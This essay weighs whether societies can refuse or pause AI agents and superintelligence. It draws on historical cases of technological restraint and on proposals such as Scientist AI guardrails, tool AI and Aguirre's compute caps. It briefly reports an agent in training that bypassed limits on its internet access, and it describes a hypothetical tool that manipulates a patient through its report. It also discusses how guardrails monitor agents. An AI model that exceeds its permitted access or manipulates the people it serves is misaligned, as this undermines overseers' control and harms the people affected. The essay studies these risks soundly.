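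Mowshowitz welcomed much of the framework in December but found a gap in the reasoning behind it. The worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause by America alone, but not against one that includes China. Amodei's other two reasons are about whether a pause is desirable, and Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes that people can build such systems safely. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The request is fair, because "infeasible and undesirable" combines a claim about what a society can do with one about what it should do. Someone who would welcome a universal pause has good reason to work on verification, whereas opposing even a universal pause is a different disagreement with the campaigners that has little to do with competition.

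Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. If his January argument is right, stopping would achieve little, because other companies would do the same work nearly as fast. The promise makes more sense as a moral limit on what Anthropic will do, or as a signal that might persuade others.

Some companies have already paused AI development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

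Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident prompted the delay. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

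The 14-day wait is mild. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law. It also reports a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a team that waited two weeks to use it would lose about one week of progress. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep using the previous model. On the same assumption, the wait recommended for the law would set the team back 30 to 45 days for each generation.

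These pauses are evidence against the crudest version of the competition argument, in which any company that delays will fail. Anthropic delayed its next model in a close race, without waiting for a treaty, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. But the company also had something to gain from the delay. It moved more than a hundred further staff to safety work and, by its own account, found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Karpf points out that Anthropic was also winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, which tends to benefit the leader.

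The length of the pauses matters more. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that China is generally six to twelve months behind them. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anyone who accepts all five steps of the competition argument would still expect a leader to take a short break if it could do so without losing its lead. Anthropic's customers could also keep using its existing agents during the delay. A much harder test of the argument would be a company giving up a class of agents for longer than its lead while its rivals carried on.

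## Technologies that societies have refused, paused or given up

Societies have turned down useful technologies several times, contrary to what people who think competition rules out refusal often claim. But these cases support the opt-out thesis only if the refused technologies resembled AI agents in the ways that matter, such as how much people stood to gain and how easily they could cheat.

### Two collections of cases

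Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, studies "resisted technological temptations." *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a drug because nobody would buy it doesn't count. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to investigate.

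AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished investigations, with rough estimates of what restraint costs:

- Geoengineering, mainly cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power, in some of the countries that restrict it: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
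- Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the covid pandemic.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concluded that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. He thought scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development. For example, climate researchers avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. The number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold. Korzekwa also found that limiting a technology's use slows its development, because people who build less of it learn less about how to build it cheaply.

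His biggest doubt was about who would have received the money. A cooler climate may be worth trillions, but whoever cooled it could not charge the world for the benefit. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its covid vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not changing that fast. So the people who refuse a technology may lose little money themselves, even when society loses a fortune. Such cases are weak evidence about whether companies that expect to profit from AI agents would refuse them.

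The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a wider range of cases in his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which covers technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many at the time thought them inevitable. He listed about 160 candidates, many of which he had yet to investigate. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply followed their interests.

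Some of Maas's examples are not refusals in the sense that matters for the opt-out thesis. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine. Poor batteries are a more obvious explanation, and either way, nobody decided that society should do without the cars. The useful cases are those in which somebody wanted a technology, could probably have had it, and either chose to give it up or met deliberate opposition from others.

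### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969, the decision that later encouraged Joy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but did not provide for inspectors. It came into force in 1975, and nearly every state has since joined.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes,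 defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The convention therefore failed to restrain one of the world's two strongest military powers for most of its first two decades. Yet the United States did without these weapons then and suffered no obvious harm. Step 4 of the competition argument, that whoever abstains while others build loses, was false in this case. The main reason is probably that germs are poor weapons for a country with nuclear missiles. They act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the side that releases them.

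Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the three AI Impacts case studies, points out in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today. Some may have secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did, but a state that hides its programme can't publicly threaten anyone with it, and it risks being discovered whenever it tests a weapon or hires a scientist.

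### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to wait. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

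About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to let most of the work resume under rules that became stricter as the risk increased. Dangerous experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous germs, remained on hold. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. It relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience with the technique and the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 the company Genentech had made human insulin with altered bacteria.

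The moratorium lasted seven months. Scientists found it easier to accept because it covered only some experiments, they expected it to end, and few of them yet had money at stake, since Genentech was not founded until 1976. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a 2016 survey of arguments about AI risk, cites a study by Grace that found similarities between the concerns at Asilomar and those about AI, including that the risks were new and hard to reason about. But the commercial situation in 1974 was very different from that of AI companies now.

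### Cloned and gene-edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists introduced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed reproductive cloning, the production of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Members of the United Nations disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty. Nobody has yet shown that they have cloned a person, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method.

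Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and few doctors or parents would accept such odds. Couples who can't conceive have other options, including donated eggs or sperm. Laws against human cloning probably helped prevent it, but there was little demand for it.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used it to try to make children resistant to HIV. A journalist found his trial in a Chinese register in November 2018, and He then announced that twin girls had been born. A third edited child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. The children's fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus by washing their sperm, so editing gave the families little benefit over this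 safer method.

He Jiankui needed only a small team and widely available tools to break the international norm against creating gene-edited babies, and no authority stopped him in time. But no wave of imitators followed, and China tightened its criminal law. Punishing violators afterwards can sustain a norm if society can survive the occasional violation. This norm may be weakening, though, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

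### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

Italy had built four nuclear power stations by the time the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In a referendum in November 1987, large majorities of voters backed three measures against the nuclear industry. The measures concerned only the choice of sites, payments to local councils and the national electricity company's projects abroad, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power and had closed the remaining reactors by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. In 2025 another government approved a draft law that would allow new reactors.

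Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, then reversed that extension after Fukushima. It closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Although the phase-out took 21 years, Germany gave up a working technology in which companies had invested heavily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lock-in makes refusal impossible.

Both countries met their demand for electricity by burning gas and coal, building wind turbines and solar panels, and trading power with their neighbours. Italy buys electricity from France, which gets most of its supply from reactors, so Italians refused only to have reactors in their own country. Korzekwa uses the two countries to show how local such norms are.

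Restraint in a leading country can still have effects abroad. The first American nuclear plant begun after 1978 was not finished until 2023. No law forbade building more, but Heninger says regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical to build. He believes this slowed research everywhere, since countries that build reactors today still use types developed before 1970. He argues that innovation in most industries depends on a few places, and that when regulation stifles it in one of them, the work doesn't simply move elsewhere. He is responding to the common claim that restrictions only drive research abroad, though AI researchers can work from almost anywhere, unlike nuclear engineers, who can't take a reactor with them.

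### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, concentrated gunmaking in a few places and required official permission for orders. Perrin thought the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. With nuclear weapons in mind, he offered the story as proof that people can choose to give up a technology.

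Historians of Japan have found much less of a refusal than the "250-year" firearms ban in Maas's list suggests. The shoguns and regional lords kept stocks of guns and schools of gunnery. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes farmers using registered guns to drive off animals that ate their crops. Armies stopped competing to get better guns mainly because there were almost no wars after 1638. Japan's policy was therefore closer to gun control in a country at peace than to a ban.

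Japan's case still fits Dafoe's account of competition. Japan could let its guns become outdated while it had no dangerous rivals, and it rearmed rapidly when American warships arrived in 1853.

### Mirror bacteria since 2024

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria work by fitting the shapes of particular molecules, so they might not affect it. If it could also find enough food, it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

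CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned of this danger in December 2024. Their article in Science came with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had wanted to create mirror organisms until their own analysis changed their minds. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives the example of Kate Adamala, the Science article's lead author, who had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research.

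Official bodies responded quickly to the prospect of mirror organisms, which nobody has yet built. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before such organisms become possible (*Mirror Life*, 2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. On 28 July the American government issued a policy on dangerous biological research (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). A footnote in the policy adds mirror organisms to the research that federal money may not support (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026). Infection Control Today (2026) reported in August that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

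These measures leave large gaps. The research training organisation CITI Program notes that the American policy does not ban privately funded work, and that such a ban would require further legislation. There is also no binding global prohibition, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Scientists disagree about where a ban should begin, because mirror-image molecules are useful in themselves. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of mirror-image amino acids, and the techniques for making larger mirror molecules also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, therefore finds that prevention is harder than the wide agreement among scientists suggests.

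Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a July 2026 plan by researchers at RAND's *Mirror Life* project. The researchers think prevention has to succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because the knowledge to reproduce it could spread quickly. They expect few reliable warning signs and note that the materials are available worldwide, so they want the United States to work with China and other rivals from the start. They warn that a bloc of allies acting alone could provoke the competition it wanted to avoid.

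Mint concludes that the moratorium has held so far. This is weak evidence that scientists resisted temptation, because hardly anyone could have broken the moratorium by now. The 2024 group thought the capability was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years. The better evidence is that scientists who wanted to build these organisms stopped trying. They will find it harder to hold back as the work gets easier, and researchers at the University of Minnesota have already used non-living chemicals to assemble a synthetic cell that can grow and divide for a few generations.

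### Five features compared

The table compares the six cases on the features most likely to affect whether restraint lasts, and adds two classes of AI system.

| Technology | Expected gain | Capable actors | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers, larger for others | Dozens of states | Hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975, with a Soviet breach from the start |
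| Recombinant DNA | Large, but distant in 1974 | A limited number of specialist laboratories | Hard in private; easier once scientists published | Safer versions of the same experiments | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Cloned or edited children | Small for most parents | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Fertility treatment, embryo screening, donors | Cloning: since 1997; editing: until a breach in 2018 |
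| Nuclear power in Italy | Large | The Italian state and its power companies | Easy | Gas, coal, renewables, imports | Since 1987, now under review |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Small in peacetime | The shogunate and regional lords | Fairly easy for workshops | Swords, bows and the guns already in store | About 250 years of control, without a full ban |
| Mirror bacteria | Prestige; perhaps a weapon | Nobody yet | Hard | Mirror molecules made without living cells | Two years |
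| AI agents now on sale | Large and immediate | Many firms, and anyone with a copy of a capable model | Easy for public products, hard for private use | Human work; AI that only answers | No general restraint |
| Superintelligence | Enormous if people can control it | A few companies and states | Data centres are visible, their purpose is not | More limited AI | Pauses of weeks |

Restraint lasted longest where those who had to hold back expected little benefit from the technology or could get most of that benefit another way. Italy is the partial exception, because it gave up something of considerable value for more than 30 years, but it acted alone and could import what it needed. None of the six cases involved all the capable states giving up a technology that each expected to bring it a large advantage and had no substitute for. The cases therefore disprove the claim that societies never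 refuse useful technologies, but they do not refute the strong form of the design-only thesis for the world as a whole.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of economic arguments about AI, offers a counterexample from the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned the export of textile machines and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of a cotton mill, and soon helped to build one in Rhode Island. The review concludes that Britain failed to slow the spread of its machines meaningfully, and that history has few precedents for restricting technologies that might raise output tenfold. However, Britain was trying to keep its machines to itself while its rivals wanted them, so the case is better evidence about export controls on AI chips than about countries that agree to refuse a technology together.

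### Cases that nobody counted

Researchers built both collections by looking for cases that seemed to show restraint. These cases are enough to refute the claim that societies never refuse a technology, but they can't show how often refusal works. A longlist of 160 might be a large or tiny share of the dangerous technologies that people seriously considered, and nobody has a list of all attempts at refusal, including the failures.

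Maas argues that people tend to underestimate restraint. The weapons that states abandoned are less well remembered than the ones they built. When people do remember an abandoned weapon, they often assume that it could never have worked and that states would have raced to build it if they had thought it could. They are sometimes right. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were dangerous and expensive, and long-range missiles made them largely unnecessary.

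Secret violations distort the record in the other direction. A researcher making the same table in 1985 would probably have listed the Soviet Union as a suspected violator at most, without knowing the size of Biopreparat, its biological weapons program. The last column is therefore least reliable for the technologies that are hardest to detect, and a long period without a known breach is stronger evidence of compliance for power stations than for biological weapons. Any count would also miss an AI company that secretly broke a limit on training until someone revealed it.

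The record is also short. Heninger observes that most of the evidence is for worldwide pauses of about 50 years. He considers this useful for thinking about a pause of a century, but not one of a thousand years. He doubts that a police state would do better over that long a period, because every generation has to persuade the next to maintain its institutions.

### How Asilomar became a design rule

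Berg's letter stopped certain experiments, and the Asilomar conference then decided how scientists could carry them out safely. Asilomar is therefore an example of a pause rather than a refusal, and genetic engineering went on to spread to laboratories and drug companies all over the world. But the scientists at the meeting might have found it harder to agree on rules if a hundred laboratories had already been running the experiments. The pause also gave biologists time to develop bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A moratorium can be useful to people who hold the design-only thesis, because it lets them settle the design before habits and investments make it hard to change.

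Most of the other refusals still allow something closely related. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research on vaccines and other defences. Many countries forbid the birth of a cloned child but let scientists study cloned cells, and the proposed rules on mirror life would still allow mirror-image drugs. These exceptions make a refusal much easier to accept, because they preserve most of the benefits. They also make cheating easier to hide. The Soviet Union, for example, disguised its weapons laboratories as civilian ones.

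Design rules can also have the effect of a refusal. Safety requirements made new American nuclear plants so expensive that companies stopped ordering them, although regulators never set out to abolish new plants. A government that required every AI agent to pass expensive tests could likewise remove some classes of agent from the market without banning them.

*The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on restraining advanced AI, argues that governments need largely the same means to slow or steer AI development as to stop it. Either way, they must be able to monitor training, and to make restraint last they need some way to check on one another. If that is right, some people who dismiss a ban as unenforceable face the same problem with safety rules, because a developer who could hide a forbidden training run could also hide one that ignored the required safety techniques. The paper makes an exception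 for rules based on legal liability or company reports, which may need much less monitoring. Asilomar's rules also needed little monitoring, because most of the scientists depended on public grants and the good opinion of their colleagues. A company with its own data centre and billions of dollars in revenue depends less on either.

### How AI agents compare

The largest difference between AI agents and these technologies is the expected gain. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, might not pay off and offered no profit along the way. AI agents earn money at every stage. A LessWrong reader replying to Heninger made a similar objection about nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules. Korzekwa also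 expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

Mint lists five conditions that made restraint on mirror life possible. Scientists in the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. AI agents as a whole meet none of these conditions. For superintelligence, some pioneers have called for a ban, but commercial money is already invested and states are already competing.

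Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models or make the chips they need, so in the number of capable actors, AI training looks more like nuclear power than like gene editing. But a finished model is software, and if it had leaked or its developer had released it to the public, a country that banned it could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Germany could dismantle its reactors without facing this problem. Heninger thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop a finished one from spreading, which favours refusing systems that don't yet exist.

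Training is also easier to detect than use. Inspectors can find a large data centre, even if they can't tell from outside what it is doing, but they have little chance of finding every copy of an agent that runs on an ordinary server. The comparison with reactors therefore works fairly well for training but badly for use.

People already use AI agents, so a general ban would be more like Germany's exit from nuclear power than the promise not to build mirror bacteria. Germany had fewer than 20 working reactors, all at known sites, and it had other sources of electricity. A country that wanted to give up agents would have to change how millions of people and firms work, and the difficulty would depend largely on what could replace the agents. It could ban superintelligence, which no one has built, without taking anything out of use.

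One precedent for international agreement is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, reports that one group of researchers drew a lesson for AI from this: rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. That lesson counts against Amodei's hope that a wider American lead will make limits easier to negotiate. Other researchers in the review find the episode somewhat encouraging because it shows that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most then fail.

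Finally, superintelligence might leave less room for failure than most of these technologies did. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants carry about twice the risk of one, so building half as many roughly halves a country's risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, halving the number of projects might help much less. The ban on biological weapons was worth having even though the Soviet Union broke it, and the norm against editing embryos survived He Jiankui's violation, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one well-equipped laboratory ignored it.

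## Building AI systems that are not agents

Italy could give up nuclear power partly because it could buy electricity from its neighbours. Some AI researchers want to offer a similar substitute for agents by building systems that answer very hard questions but take no actions. If these systems could deliver most of the medical and scientific advances that people hope to get from superintelligence, societies that refused agents would give up much less. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hope that such a substitute would also make it easier for countries to agree on rules against the worst dangers.

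### Karnofsky's map and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought tool AI to wide attention in May 2012, in a critique of the research group now called MIRI. The group was trying to work out what goals would keep a superintelligent agent from harming people. Karnofsky asked why anyone needed to build an agent at all.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against Karnofsky's idea of tool AI and quotes his central passages. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two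 steps in nearly all modern software, and that people should expect a generally intelligent machine to work the same way. He saw no reason for such a machine to trick anyone, because it would not be trying to achieve anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in June 2012 that maps make the problem look easier than it is. A driver can see at a glance whether a route makes sense. A plan to cure a disease might have more consequences than anyone could read, so the machine would have to choose which to show. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, and much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid was how to teach a machine this.

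A discussion under Karnofsky's post, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, describes a machine that has to get rid of a patient's disease and predicts how he will react to its report. It gets rid of the disease by writing a report so terrifying that he dies. The commenter who discusses this case replies that a proper tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so that it never picks words for their effect on the reader. That seems right, but it means engineers have to work to build a tool AI and can't get one just by leaving out the last step.

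The person reading the display is also a weak safeguard. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, so their approval can become the rubber stamp that Feng and colleagues worry about.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, whose description of artificial bacteria had alarmed Joy, questioned in 2019 whether very capable AI had to be a single system. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a large collection of AI services. Each does a bounded task within a fixed amount of time and computation, delivers a result and stops. For a trip to Lisbon, one service might find flights, another forecast prices and a third check the visa rules.

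Drexler thought AI research could work this way. One service would propose designs, another would train them, a third would test them, and engineers would choose among the results. AI technology could then improve very quickly without any single program improving itself. He was answering people who assumed that rapid progress required a self-improving agent.

However, services can be combined into an agent. A company that connects the flight finder to the price forecaster and a payment service has built a system that books trips by itself. Drexler did not deny that people could build dangerous agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated."

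His picture of many specialised services only partly fits today's industry, since a single language model can now translate, write programs and explain visa rules. The idea of bounded tasks fits better, because a developer can still give a general model one job and a fixed budget, then erase its records.

### Scientist AI

Karnofsky expected tools to come about more or less by default, but Yoshua Bengio thinks researchers have to design them deliberately, because current training methods may produce goals that nobody intended. A language model first learns to imitate human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and developers then reward it for answers that human judges approve of. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, says agency depends on intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and direction towards a goal. It wants to build a system with as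 much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls this system Scientist AI and divides it into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It keeps several theories in play and weights each by how probable the evidence makes it:

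probability of harm = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of harm if the theory is true)

Suppose two theories of how a new drug works both fit the trials so far. The first is 60 percent likely to be true and implies a 0.1 percent risk of liver failure. The second is 40 percent likely and implies a 50 percent risk. The weighted average risk is about 20 percent, so a careful doctor would wait for more evidence. A system that kept only the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Keeping the uncertainty matters most when the data have not yet ruled out a theory that predicts severe harm.

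A newer version of the design concentrates on training and relies on two measures. The first, contextualization, separates facts from reports of what people said. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a measured average temperature for Zagreb enters the data as a fact, while a forecast that the world will warm by a certain amount enters as the statement that a particular person made it. The system then has to estimate whether the forecast is true, partly because its truth would help explain why people believe it. A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off becomes evidence about what people write, and the system gets no reward for imitating it.

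The second measure is consequence-invariance, which means that training scores the system's predictions against a fixed dataset and never against what happens after somebody acts on them. A system rewarded for predictions about events it could influence might learn to make those predictions come true. LawZero compares this danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

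Bengio's group also wants to use the system as a guardrail on other companies' agents. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of certain harms with and without that action. If the difference is too large, the guardrail blocks the action. The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a series of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 percent, but it estimates a 30 percent chance that giving the user this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system withholds it.

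Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They sort possible predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

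probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The dispute is over whether the two numbers are small. The paper argues that *R* is small because a great harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which a random error is very unlikely to produce. It argues that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper measures neither number on a real system.

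The result also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, people who misuse an honest predictor, or the safety of agents built on one.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

By November 2026, LawZero had a design, a theorem and a lot of new funding, but it had not published a test of a working Scientist AI. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. That is a large gap, because training cannot start until an enormous amount of text has been sorted into facts and claims.

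The only experiment on LawZero's list of papers tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it doesn't show that the new design would predict anything well.

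LawZero had about 40 employees in July and had not settled on a final product, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Nvidia donated computing resources the same month. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars, and that the plan includes a dedicated computing centre in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

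LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Because the guardrail is meant for agents already in use, LawZero is for now improving a world with agents rather than replacing it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying, when LawZero launched, that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If systems that don't act are always somewhat less capable, the guardrail will be weakest against the most dangerous agents.

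### Aguirre's three circles

Aguirre focuses more on what the law should allow than on how a safe system would work inside. He draws the three properties he doesn't want combined (autonomy, generality and intelligence) as overlapping circles. A protein-folding program is highly intelligent in one narrow field. A self-driving car has autonomy and some intelligence but can't write a contract. A chatbot that only answers questions may be both general and intelligent. He considers all of these useful tools. He uses AGI for systems with all three properties, taking it to mean "autonomous general intelligence" rather than the usual "artificial general intelligence".

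His proposal sets two hard limits on computation: 10^27 calculations to train a model and 10^20 calculations per second to run one. The first limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty and about 50 times outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. The second is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. A cluster of that size would need about four months to reach the training limit.

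Below these limits, the rules depend on how many of the three circles a system falls into. A system that is strong in none would need no approval. Developers of a system that is strong in two would have to register its training and submit the system to independent safety audits before release. Developers of one that is strong in all three would need approval of a safety plan before training began, and would later have to show that people could control the system and switch it off.

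Aguirre wants to add financial pressure through strict liability for systems where the three circles meet, so a victim would not have to prove anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning the victim could recover the whole loss from any one responsible company. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. If a highly capable agent emptied a customer's bank account, for example, she could sue its developer even if another company had been running it.

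Ordinary liability rules would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive. A system counts as passive only if it would remain largely unable to act alone after modest modification, so a chatbot that anyone could turn into an agent with a little extra software would not qualify.

The caps would stop a very large Scientist AI as well as very large agents, but guardrails could still be useful because the agents they monitor would be under the same cap. The liability rules allow agents but make them expensive to sell. A company confident in its agent might pay for the insurance and sell it anyway.

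### Gwern's two arguments

In an essay first posted in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a world relying on AI tools rather than agents would not last. He gives one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. When engineers speed up some steps of a process, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, eight for the machine's work and two for a person's check. Removing the check saves a fifth of the time. If the machine then becomes 100 times faster, the task takes 2.08 minutes with the check, which accounts for 96 percent of that time. Removing the check now makes the task 26 times faster. So the better AI becomes, the more a company gains by dropping human approval.

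The person's contribution may also shrink. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked among moves that the computers suggested. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. In a job like that, a human check slows the work and makes the result worse.

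How much human review slows a system down depends on how long the other steps take. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution almost at once, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If an experiment takes two weeks, a day of human review adds about 7 percent to the time. Gwern's argument is therefore strong for share trading and software but weak for much of medicine, the most popular reason for building superintelligence. Gwern also grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

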